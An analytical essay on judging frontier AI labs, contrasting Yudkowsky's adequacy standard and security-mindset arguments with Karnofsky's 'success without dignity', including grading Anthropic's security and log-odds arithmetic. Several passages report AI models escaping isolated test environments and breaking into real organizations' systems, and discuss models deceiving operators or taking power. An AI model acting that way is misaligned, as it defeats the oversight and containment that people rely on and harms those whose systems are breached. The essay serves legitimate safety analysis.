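# Judging AI labs: what an adequate civilization would do versus success without dignity

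## Where the two standards come from

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems say that the technology could lead to catastrophe, and that they build it because others would do it worse. Observers disagree about how to judge such a company. One standard is what a competent society would demand of anyone doing something so dangerous. The other is whether the company's work improves the prospects of a world as disorganized as ours.

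A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when it could pursue other aims without being caught or stopped. AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with unintended aims permanently take control from humans.

Anthropic states the labs' justification briefly in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which lays out the values the company wants its models to have. The company calls its own position "peculiar" because it thinks AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in history, yet develops AI anyway. It describes this as a "calculated bet" that makes sense if powerful AI is coming regardless. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that, in that case,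 labs focused on safety must build it.

The reasoning is older than Anthropic. On 25 May 2015, some months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost definitely could not stop itself from developing AI. He thought that, if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email opens the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that became public largely through the two men's lawsuit.

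Both versions compare the lab with whoever would otherwise be in front, which can be a very low bar. Any developer other than Google passes Altman's test. A lab could also be more careful than every rival and still run a serious risk of catastrophe. Both versions also rest on the premise that AI is coming regardless, which each new lab helps make true. So even if the justification is correct, it doesn't settle how good a lab's conduct has to be.

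### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

The terms for the more demanding standard come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) distinguishes three ideas that are easy to confuse when people ask whether a society has already taken its good opportunities.

Economists call a price efficient, relative to some observer, when that observer cannot predict its average movement. The price may still jump around, and it need not be fair or reflect good judgment. Suppose a stock has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so someone who knows only these odds cannot expect to profit by trading.

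Inexploitability is a weaker property, because a price can be predictably wrong while nobody can make money from the error. Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville, where 10,000 houses come up for sale. Some 20,000 fools believe that prices can only rise, while 10,000 fund managers expect the local oil business to collapse. In a stock market, the managers would sell short: they would borrow the asset, sell it, and buy it back after the fall, and their selling would lower the price. Nobody can short a particular house, so the fools bid against each other until half of them give up. But any investor can buy a house that is priced too low, so Boomville ends up with many overpriced houses and few bargains.

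He also gives an example from his own experience. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, one betting site put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60% while a larger one put it at 80%. The gap seemed to offer an easy profit, but after the first site's fees, its $850 limit on each bet and his income taxes, he estimated that he would gain only about $30. Removing the fees and limits would not have helped him, because other bettors would already have closed the gap. The obstacles that kept him from profiting also kept the error from being corrected, and this pattern matters well beyond betting.

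Adequacy extends the analysis to things other than money. Yudkowsky's wife suffered from winter depression, for which the standard treatment is half an hour a day in front of a 10,000-lux light box. He wondered whether resistant cases would respond to far more light, from about 130 LED bulbs strung around the home. A sensible objection is that somebody would surely have tested the idea already and told doctors, because the market is so large. Resistant severe cases might amount to 3% of Americans, or about nine million people, and the bulbs would cost each of them around $1,000.

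Yudkowsky searched for a few hours, found no such test, and put up the bulbs. He reports that they mostly cured his wife's depression. This is a single case with no control, and he would bet only at close to even odds that no researcher had ever tried it. The story illustrates that the lack of a published test counts against an idea only to the extent that medical researchers reliably test ideas of that kind, and he didn't trust them to.

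He then defines a part of society as adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people in it have already taken the obvious opportunities to save more lives than that for less money. Adequacy is always relative to a stated good and a stated price. A health system might have no opportunities left to save a life for ten dollars but plenty to save one for a thousand, in which case it is adequate at ten dollars a life but not at a thousand.

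Calling a society "inadequate" is nearly useless without naming the good it failed to secure and the sacrifice that good would have required. One can always imagine a wiser society that would have done better, so without a stated sacrifice every society is inadequate. Anyone who calls a frontier lab inadequate should name both. The good might be a lower chance of AI takeover, and the sacrifice might be six months of delay or a given loss of revenue.

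### Why one altruist can fix one broken part

Yudkowsky uses a deliberately crude model of academic research to explain why obvious opportunities to solve a problem can go unused for years even when plenty of people care about it. In the model, a project happens only if a researcher wants to do it and a grantmaker wants to pay for it.

The researchers want citations. Their threshold is two per workday, the rate at which somebody is sure to take a visible project. A project expected to bring 80 citations for 40 days of work meets it. The average paper brings far fewer per workday. The grantmakers, at first, care only about doing good, and they will fund anything that buys a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), roughly a year of life in good health, for $100.

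If a neglected project would yield 1,000 QALYs per dollar but few citations, no ordinary researcher will take it on. But a single researcher who cares more about QALYs than citations can fix this by taking the project to the saintly grantmakers, who will gladly fund it. A second such researcher can take on the next-best project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar. As each one arrives, the best remaining opportunity gets a little worse, which means the field is becoming more adequate.

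In another version of the example, the grantmakers want prestige, which Yudkowsky measures in microHawkings, or millionths of an association with Stephen Hawking. At a threshold of 20 microHawkings per dollar, somebody will take any visible chance to share a headline with Hawking for $50,000. Only projects that clear the thresholds for both citations and prestige get done.

A project that yields 100 QALYs per dollar, ten thousand times what the saints would have required, can still go undone if it clears neither the researchers' bar nor the grantmakers'. An altruistic researcher finds nobody to fund it, and an altruistic grantmaker finds no qualified researcher willing to do it. Either could fix the problem if the other half of the system worked, but since both halves are broken, two altruists have to turn up at the same time and find each other. Yudkowsky concedes that the argument has missing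 pieces, since academia matches researchers with funders much less smoothly than a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers. If anything, this makes things harder for the two altruists.

In the model, everyone competes hard for something other than the good the system is supposed to provide, which leaves no spare money or attention for a newcomer who is merely better at providing that good. Yudkowsky uses the term "Free Energy Fallacy" for the mistake of seeing a system perform badly at its supposed purpose and concluding that one could easily outcompete the people inside it.

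He was writing about academia, but a lab that joins the AI race to make it safer is in a similar position to the model's lone altruist. If careless developers are the only problem, a careful developer can do a lot of good by taking their place. But if investors also reward speed, and rivals take the opportunities a cautious lab passes up, the lab must compete for capital and customers on the terms of the system it hoped to improve, and its good intentions may not achieve much. We can't tell from the toy model which description fits the AI industry.

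It can also make a reader cynical about everything. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-skepticism even slightly can argue that almost anything is inadequate, and he suggests checking what a cynical explanation rules out. His example is the American babies who died of liver damage while the law kept hospitals from selling a safer nutritional formula across state lines. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy the formula in Boston. Few would have made such efforts if parents didn't much care, so the deaths can't be explained that way. The claim that a lab doesn't really care about safety should be tested the same way. If it is true, the lab should rarely give up anything valuable for safety, and outsiders can check whether it does.

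### What each text was for

The two standards are based on five pieces written between 2017 and 2023. The pieces address different questions, and only one was written to grade AI projects.

Yudkowsky wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* for individuals who wonder when they can expect to do something unusually well, in science, in business or on eBay. He didn't write it as a standard for judging AI labs.

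The grading comes in a memo from the same year, which MIRI held back until 30 May 2022. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) asks what a project would need before it was fit to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. His colleague Rob Bensinger explained in the comments that MIRI staff had wanted to release the memo for years but had never produced a revision they liked, so they published it almost unedited. They had also come to think that candid conversation improved humanity's chances.

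Bensinger quotes a 2017 MIRI strategy summary that lists what an "operationally adequate" project would have, including strong operational security, a practice of keeping research private, trustworthy command, and a heavy priority on alignment work. The list also includes security mindset, the habit of looking for a tight argument that a system cannot fail instead of patching the failures one happens to imagine. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all the conditions.

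The meaning of "adequate" changed between the book and the memo. In the book, it describes a part of society, judged at a given price. In the memo, it describes a single project, whose requirements depend on how dangerous the task is, however expensive they are to meet. The adequacy standard takes its requirements from the memo, and the book gives a reason to expect that labs will fall short of them even when the people inside mean well.

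The talk of dignity came later, in an online chat Yudkowsky held with anonymous invitees in September 2021 and published in transcript that November. One invitee asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were dictator, and he first replied that he didn't know. He saw no way out through hard work alone and could only hope for some unforeseen luck. He thought that preparing for it probably looked like trying to "die with more dignity" on the most likely course of events. He attributed his pessimism mainly to technical difficulty, and said that some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed like the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. His low estimate of humanity's chances was therefore not a criticism of those labs in particular.

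On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky developed the phrase into a post that announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. His concern was now how people could keep working and think clearly under despair, when doubling the chance of survival only moves it from about 0% to about 0%. He advised them to aim for dignity instead, which he defined as a contribution to humanity's log odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a tiny chance still counts as progress. The post ends by playing on the April Fools' date, but its argument is serious.

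*Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky's March 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, gives the rival standard its name. Karnofsky asks whether humanity could avoid AI takeover even if the communities and research fields devoted to that risk barely grew from then on and produced no major surprises. He puts the chance above 10% and thinks many imperfect measures could raise it. He too is writing about the world's prospects. He expects even the best labs to contain reckless people but offers no way to rate a lab, so applying his essay to labs means extending it beyond what he wrote.

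A lab meets the adequacy standard if it satisfies the requirements a competent civilization would set for building dangerous AI. It meets the success-without-dignity standard if its conduct raises the chance of a good outcome in the world as it is, even if that conduct is messy.

The two standards can lead to different verdicts on the same lab. A lab with poor security may fall well short of adequacy and still improve the odds of success if its alignment research makes every developer's systems safer. Each standard also comes with expectations about what labs will do when safety gets expensive, which can be checked against the record of the past few years. Labs also hear how people judge them, and may respond well or badly. The standards can therefore be tested on how well they predict events and how well they motivate labs to improve.

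## The case for holding labs to what an adequate civilization would do

Yudkowsky wrote his memo in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what qualities a good AGI project would need, and what would count as minimal, adequate and good performance on each. Yudkowsky had been complaining that "there is no good guy group in AGI", meaning that researchers who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join. He replied that he tended to see only "adequate" and "not adequate", but he supplied a scale anyway. Its two lowest grades, token and improving, both fall short of adequate.

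### The six requirements

| Requirement | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who opposes alignment work holds the real power | A contract gives control of the technology to researchers who understand alignment, instead of to the board | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands the danger |
| Research closure | Researchers can keep a discovery private, at some cost to themselves | A group inside the project works in secret with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and only people who need a piece of information get it |
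| Operational security | Random people cannot wander through the building | The project encrypts its files, and "your little brother" cannot steal them | Major governments cannot steal the technology unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders say vague things about sharing the benefits | Leaders openly favor a good future for everyone and would release a cancer cure if they had one | Leaders commit to an explicit long-run goal for humanity, and put not destroying it first |
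| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that AI will not automatically do what they want | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong | A technical lead with full security mindset has almost unlimited authority |
| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | The project can reach a chosen goal a year or more before the general field | The project has a two-year lead over everyone else |

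Command is about who can overrule the people who understand the danger. Yudkowsky's example of the wrong person to have that power is Larry Page, Google's co-founder. By Yudkowsky's account, Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically and might see any attempt to align it as keeping it "chained up". At the adequate grade, the board would not object if the technical leaders stood ready to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tried to give the AI away. That is a lot to ask of a board, and it makes the world safer only if the technical leaders have better judgment than the directors.

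Closure stops a project's staff from giving away dangerous knowledge, and operational security stops outsiders from taking it. At the token grade of closure, a researcher may decline to publish an idea, but some colleague always replies that another group will publish it in six months.

Yudkowsky's long-run goal for the common good requirement is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He cares about the leaders' values because he expects the operators of the first AGI to hold a veto over everything anyone later does with such systems. A small group with narrow sympathies could then block most of the future's value, even if its AI worked as planned.

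When two projects merge, the new project gets the lower of their grades. If a project in which everyone accepts secrecy joins one in which only some people do, the merged project is an open organization with a closed group inside it. If a project that screens its staff joins one that only has them sign nondisclosure agreements, the merged project has unscreened staff. Yudkowsky says something similar is true of the other requirements, though resources must be an exception, since two merged labs have more computers and researchers than either had. The same reasoning applies to any lab that gives contractors access to its systems.

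By these grades, neither of the leading labs of 2017 came close to adequate. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for adequate resources. He guessed that if it also closed and secured its research, and somehow acquired both an alignment mindset and trustworthy command, it "might be possible to save the Earth". OpenAI was doing significantly better safety research but lagged on several other requirements. He wrote that if he had a lot of money and wanted a serious contender out of OpenAI, he would found a separate organization with the researchers who could pass screening. A self-selected group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, without going through his screening.

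### A threshold for survival

The scale has grades above adequate, but Yudkowsky mostly advised against aiming for them. Excellent security would be military-grade, but he found it hard to see how a project could seek such protection without handing power to people it couldn't trust. The top grade for resources was a single global project with far more computing power than anyone else, no rivals, and ten or more extra years to get alignment right. He labeled that grade "unrealistic" and told readers not to attempt it, because he thought they could not give such a project trustworthy command and would only create a more dangerous competitor.

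An adequate lab, in the sense of Yudkowsky's memo, has just enough of each quality to have a real chance in the scenario he considered most likely, and is still far from ideal. In a 2017 strategy summary that Bensinger quoted beneath the memo, MIRI wrote that such a project would build an AGI with the bare minimum of abilities and use it for a small set of science and engineering tasks, enough to end the period in which some other AGI might destroy the world.

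Yudkowsky expected the project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough even for that. During that year, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power, and immediately cause a catastrophe. Leaked ideas would also be dangerous, because a rival might use them to build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labor. The project therefore needs secrecy and security to prevent theft and leaks, and enough of a lead over its rivals to spend the year on alignment.

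Someone who doubts the scenario has good reason to doubt the list. If a thief with a stolen model could do serious harm but not end the world, a leak would be a recoverable disaster, and a lab could reasonably give up some secrecy for outside scrutiny. The requirements for closure and security depend most on the assumption that a thief could end the world. Those for trustworthy command and alignment mindset depend on it less, since a lab could lose control of its own system without any theft.

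### Why safety cannot come later

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, explains the skill needed to meet the alignment requirement. Coral, a computer security professional, asks her friend Amber to imagine a program that takes in one kilobyte at a time. Suppose that 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs make the program misbehave. A random input then has about one chance in 10^2300 of causing trouble, so ordinary testing will never find the flaw. But an intelligent attacker can look for a bad input directly. An AI that searches hard for ways to reach a goal could find such flaws too, even if nobody intends any harm.

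The dialogue's main example is a file of passwords. A programmer with what Coral calls ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. The computer can still reconstruct the passwords, and an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Amber suggests that this must be safer, since the thief now has to steal two things, but even hiding seven keys wouldn't help much, because whatever trick reveals the first two will probably reveal the others. Someone with security mindset stores only a one-way hash, which the computer can check a password against but cannot turn back into the password, so the system stays fairly safe even if the thief reads the file.

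The programmer who uses the hash no longer needs to assume that nobody can read the disk. Yudkowsky applies the idea to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. A developer could estimate how fast that might happen and plan to be awake for it. It would be better to have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a person approves more, because that design doesn't depend on the estimate.

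Labs still make the riskier kind of assumption when they run tests that are safe only if the models stay isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the real systems of three organizations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment.

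In the sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. The company plans to think about security once it has a prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber worried that somebody might fool the drones into giving away money, the company's head, Mr. Topaz, replied that of course nobody would program them to give money to just anyone. Coral considers the project hopeless because Topaz can imagine his system working as he intends but can't imagine it failing.

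Amber asks whether the company can add security afterward, as one might put a password lock on an operating system. Coral says no, because the designers have to make every exposed part robust, along with everything those parts interact with. They also have to leave out features, because they can carefully review only so much code. For this reason OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does. Coral expects a secure version of a novel product to take at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less, and she calls that estimate very optimistic. If someone finds a faster way to work carefully, a careless rival can use the same method to go faster still.

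Appointing a safety adviser wouldn't solve the problem either. The adviser would have limited influence and would use up some of it in every argument with a boss who fears that competitors will reach the market first. Amber already wants Coral to open with cheap suggestions, avoid strange scenarios and not sound alarming. Even if Topaz accepted advice on those terms, the drones would still be insecure. Coral thinks a person with security mindset needs to be at least a co-founder whom the other founders trust.

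Topaz does worry about one danger, that someone else will build merchant drones first and misuse them. Coral says that fear of a rival is far more common than fear of what one's own system might do, and that it doesn't make anyone good at security. A lab that argues a careful lab should reach AGI before a careless one is showing fear of a rival. To show fear of its own systems, a lab has to give up time or features because of something those systems might do.

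Amber then proposes funding a safer competitor. Coral replies that investors can't recognize security mindset, so they will put another Topaz in charge, and the original Topaz will rush his product out when he hears about it. This prediction is uncomfortable for anyone who founds a new lab in the name of safety. But it comes from a story whose author controls both speakers, and Topaz never gets the chance to learn. The dialogue explains how good intentions could fail, but we need evidence about real labs to know whether they behave like the drone company.

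### What other dangerous industries do

Engineers in older industries also have to show in advance that a system will work. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an engineer from the refining and chemicals industry applies that field's methods to AI, including studying near misses and estimating risk numerically. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws lessons for AI safety frameworks from critical systems such as aircraft flight control.

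The most detailed comparison comes from Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes, an alignment researcher, spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built missile guidance systems and a component for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He disclaims real expertise but describes how they worked. They first specified exactly what the device had to do and in what conditions. They then built models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and ran tests that produced large amounts of data to compare with the predictions. A device could therefore pass a test and still worry them if its data differed from the predictions. The solar component worked on its first real use, although nobody could have tested it in the solar corona beforehand.

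Byrnes thinks nobody can yet apply this method to AGI. Suppose a developer wants an AI to found and run a company as well as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written down what Bezos should do each day for the next thirty years, because he and his employees had not yet invented some of the businesses involved. But such AIs have to behave well the first time they have an opportunity to take power irreversibly, since there will be no second attempt. Byrnes concludes that the method is the bare minimum for such a task, and that a specification would have to cover an AI's motives instead of its actions. He also thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for such engineering, and generally lack even the desire. He cites Yudkowsky's memo on this point.

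A commenter suggested a more modest goal, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineers proving that a car is safe on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometers per hour. The result would be real, but it wouldn't establish how the car handles cold rain at high speed. Another commenter observed that labs already write long specifications of how a chatbot should behave and update them as the models improve. This is the best evidence against Byrnes, because the approach has worked tolerably well for products that hundreds of millions of people use. It doesn't answer him completely, since he is talking about systems that will face situations nobody can safely rehearse. A large part of the difference between the two standards is how much weight they give to a good record with weaker systems.

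### From a passing grade to a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the argument further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. Developers train modern AI systems instead of designing each part, so they can't determine a system's aims by inspecting it. Training that produces good behavior in the lab may leave the system with strange aims, which it will pursue once it has the power.

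Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch, and to nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than operators can respond. Engineers in those fields at least understand the physics. Yudkowsky and Soares liken AI researchers to alchemists, who worked hard and sincerely but had no theory they could use to predict which of their plans would fail.

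A lab could in principle pass the 2017 memo's test by meeting all six requirements, but the book holds that nobody can pass with present knowledge. Better security or a kinder board would therefore not make it acceptable to build superintelligence. The book calls for a worldwide ban by treaty, which governments would enforce by monitoring the powerful chips needed for AI training. This is consistent with the memo's warning against a single global project to build AGI, because the treaty would stop everyone from building it. But the book is much harsher on labs than the memo was. In its view, the most useful things a lab could do are to stop working toward superintelligence and to tell governments plainly why everyone else should stop too.

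### Why a lab would fall short

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky gives three causes for most failures to take obvious opportunities, and all three apply to AI labs to some degree.

The people who make a decision often don't suffer the harm it causes. Lab executives would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they have some reason to be careful. But their lives are a tiny part of what is at stake, and they would get much of the money and fame from winning. An executive who would accept a 5% risk of death for that money and fame imposes the same risk on billions of people who stand to gain much less and never agreed to it.

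Other failures happen because the people who decide can't get information that somebody else has. Coral's example is a website that requires passwords to have a capital letter, a number and a punctuation mark. It accepts "Password1!" and rejects a long phrase that would be harder to guess, but it still impresses customers and investors. Buyers of AI services are even less able to tell good safety work from a convincing show of it. If both attract the same number of customers, the lab that pays for good safety work is at a disadvantage.

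A system can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium, in which no one can improve matters by acting alone. Every lab might prefer that all of them take two more years over safety, but a lab that slowed down by itself would risk losing its investors and its best researchers. Yudkowsky gives an example in his memo. As he understood it, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had been trying to build a safe lead until Elon Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race" through OpenAI. On the other side of that decision, Altman told Musk in his 2015 email that he wanted to keep Google from being first.

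If these explanations are right and the industry is broken in several places at once, a single lab is as stuck as the lone altruist in Yudkowsky's model of academia. It then seems unfair to give the lab a failing grade for a defect of the whole civilization.

But a grade for adequacy is about whether it is safe to go ahead, and a lab can fail that test without being to blame. An inspector who finds cracks in a bridge should close it even if the town could never have afforded a better one. Similarly, a lab without a two-year lead still lacks that time, even if the reason is that its rivals are fast. Although the theory excuses the lab's founders for being unable to change the industry, it doesn't justify building a dangerous system anyway.

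A lab also has much more control over some of the requirements than others. Its leaders decide whom they screen, what they publish and who sits on the board, but not how far behind their competitors are or whether investors can recognize good safety work. A fair assessor would hold the lab responsible for what it controls, and for how honestly it tells the public about what it doesn't. For example, a lab that says it would slow down if others did should support laws that would slow everyone. Still, a standard nobody can meet doesn't help a customer or an employee choose between labs. For that they would have to use the lower grades on the scale, where labs do differ.

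### Grading operational security in 2026

Security is a good requirement to test this on, because some failures become public. In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup founded only months earlier by four former staffers of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, HR and IT. Cathedral ran the test under an Anthropic program that lets outside researchers look for flaws. Its agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about the company's advanced models.

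Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had entered a limited set of systems but said they never reached customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic added that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

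Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how much the intrusion matters. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it did. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for *The Washington Post*, thought the researchers had found a significant problem. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports his view that outside software is a hard problem for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

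On Yudkowsky's scale, Anthropic is clearly above the token grade. If its account is right, it protected its most valuable assets and noticed at least part of the intrusion, which fits the improving grade. The adequate grade requires that a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the technology unnoticed. A foreign intelligence service would have more time than Cathedral and would not report its success. The memo also covers any information that would let a thief recreate the code within about a year, and outsiders don't know whether the Slack messages contained any.

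The adequate grade also calls for clearance-style screening of everyone on the project, and an earlier incident is more damaging on this point. Members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026, though the company had released the model only for limited testing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it had no indication that its own systems were affected. But under the merger rule a contractor with access counts as part of the project, so strict screening of Anthropic's employees alone wouldn't be enough.

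Finally, Yudkowsky wanted the code in a guarded server room with no connection to the outside world, not on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google and sells access to its models over the internet. Its stated aims were also lower than his. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set a security standard meant to stop most thieves, but not state programs that single out the company. Anthropic therefore earns a grade of improving, and it did not claim to meet the level the memo calls adequate.

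As a defender of Anthropic could point out, the memo describes a research project with no customers, and no business could operate under its rules. But Yudkowsky derived those rules from what a thief could do with the code, so the burden on a company isn't a good reason to relax them. If today's models can't yet enable the catastrophe he had in mind, Anthropic doesn't need the server room yet. It will need one before it trains a model that can, and by then it will depend even more on customers and cloud providers.

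### Two objections

Yudkowsky considers the alignment requirement the most important, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. He wrote that meeting it "has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", with a partial exception for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that people who lack the skill can't recognize it in others, so he couldn't write instructions that would let a weak project improve. This makes the grade nearly impossible to dispute, since anyone who disagrees may lack the skill. In the first dialogue, Amber asks Coral how she knows that she has security mindset herself and isn't just overconfident. Coral answers with advice for people who underestimate themselves, and adds that overconfident people will carry on whatever anyone says.

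Defenders of the standard can give a better answer than Coral's. The memo also asks the project to write down the assumptions behind its safety case in neutral, factual terms and to monitor whether they are true. Outsiders can check that without trusting Yudkowsky. Another public test, suggested by Byrnes's account of engineering, is whether a lab can use its understanding of its model to predict in numbers how the model will behave in conditions the lab has not yet tried. Most of the other five requirements don't rely on anyone's special insight. Replacing the personal judgment with these tests makes the standard stronger, but its defenders then have to give up Yudkowsky's claim that only a few named people could run a safe project.

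The demand for a lead over rivals is harder to defend. Yudkowsky asks for at least one year in his summary and two in the adequate grade, but only one project can be two years ahead of everyone else. If several labs try to meet the requirement, each has a reason to speed up, which would probably make the race closer and leave none of them time for caution. A lab can also cite the requirement to justify moving fast now so that it can be careful later.

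Yudkowsky did suggest ways to get a lead without racing. A project could merge with DeepMind, or persuade Hassabis to publish less and put less effort into kinds of AGI that nobody could align. Both would have required cooperation among people who, by his own account, had strong reasons to compete. The 2025 book avoids the problem by proposing a worldwide ban, under which nobody needs a lead to have time. But a ban works only if governments agree to it and enforce it. Until they do, a lab won't have the extra time the memo says it needs unless it follows the memo's advice on resources, which may make the race worse.

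## Dignity measured as the log odds of survival

If no lab is adequate and governments never agree on a ban, people who expect a catastrophe must still decide what to work on. Yudkowsky addressed that problem in his April 2022 post "Death With Dignity", where he wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that nobody else's research looked likely to solve it in time.

Yudkowsky imagined a scenario in which some safety research succeeded but humanity died anyway. Chris Olah studies what goes on inside neural networks, and his methods might one day let somebody at DeepMind warn that a model could be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know. They would carry on because the warning was uncertain and their rivals were close behind, and the warning sign would soon vanish. Yudkowsky thought humanity would still have died with more dignity than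 if nobody had tried to produce a warning. It would be even more dignified if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, though he expected that Facebook's AI researchers would then destroy the world about a year later.

Yudkowsky cared about dignity partly because of how things would look on humanity's tombstone, but he also had a practical reason. He had already given it in a chat with anonymous invitees, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), where he said that people can use a lucky break only if they have prepared for it. He wanted, for example, a team of trusted people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing the results. He had only a few ideas for such a team to try, and he called them stupid, but he thought any lucky break would probably be useless without such a team. He also wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep discoveries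 private without losing pay or promotions. A lab could do this and still fall far short of the 2017 memo's requirements.

### What was serious and what was a joke

Many readers weren't sure how much of the post Yudkowsky meant seriously. Bensinger explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and the closing exchange about April Fools' Day were jokes. The pessimism was sincere, and so was the advice to work for small improvements without getting attached to the idea that they would add up to a high chance of success. Yudkowsky found this attitude motivating and recommended it as a guard against self-deception, because people who need to believe they will probably win are tempted to misjudge their chances.

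Bensinger also clarified that the post did not mean that MIRI had stopped trying to reduce the risk, or that it required its researchers to think in terms of dignity. The researchers also disagreed about the odds. In a survey he had run a year earlier, five of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

The "0%" in the post wasn't literal either. Bensinger took it to mean a chance of survival so low that people could make a lot of progress and still not reach 10%. He would have been shocked if Yudkowsky had meant one in a billion, but he didn't think that reading it as one in 100,000 was obviously a misunderstanding.

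Other readers objected to the estimate itself. A critic wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* partly because he thought the post's near-certainty of doom was wrong and would be very damaging if the community adopted it. Lawfare describes Yudkowsky's pessimism as stable from 2022 through the 2025 book. A reader can reject his estimate and still use his way of measuring contributions, which works for any chance of survival.

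### Odds, bits and the logistic curve

If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p). A 20% chance means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, they are measured in bits, and adding one bit doubles the odds. An even chance has log odds of zero, while a 0.1% chance has odds of 1 to 999 and log odds of about −10 bits.

Log odds of L bits correspond to a probability of p = 1/(1 + 2^(−L)). Plotted against L, this gives the logistic success curve, an S shape that is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. With natural logarithms, its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% chance of survival and about 0.001 at a 0.1% chance. The same small gain in log odds therefore raises the probability of survival about 250 times as much at 50% as at 0.1%.

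| Chance before | Odds before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

When the chance of survival is tiny, doubling it nearly doubles the odds, which earns about one bit of dignity. When the chance is larger, doubling it can earn much more. Going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by six, which is 2.6 bits.

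He had used the same curve in 2017, in the second of MIRI's dialogues about security. Coral guesses that the odds against Mr. Topaz's drone company start at 1,000,000 to 1, and might improve to 200,000 to 1 if she is very polite and he accepts a few tips. That gain of 2.3 bits would raise his chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same gain would take a project from 15% to 47%, and Coral says 15% is roughly where it starts to make sense to look for improvements. She also thinks that if Topaz heard of a competitor and rushed, his chance could fall by a factor of ten. He would then lose 3.3 bits, more than he would gain from her advice.

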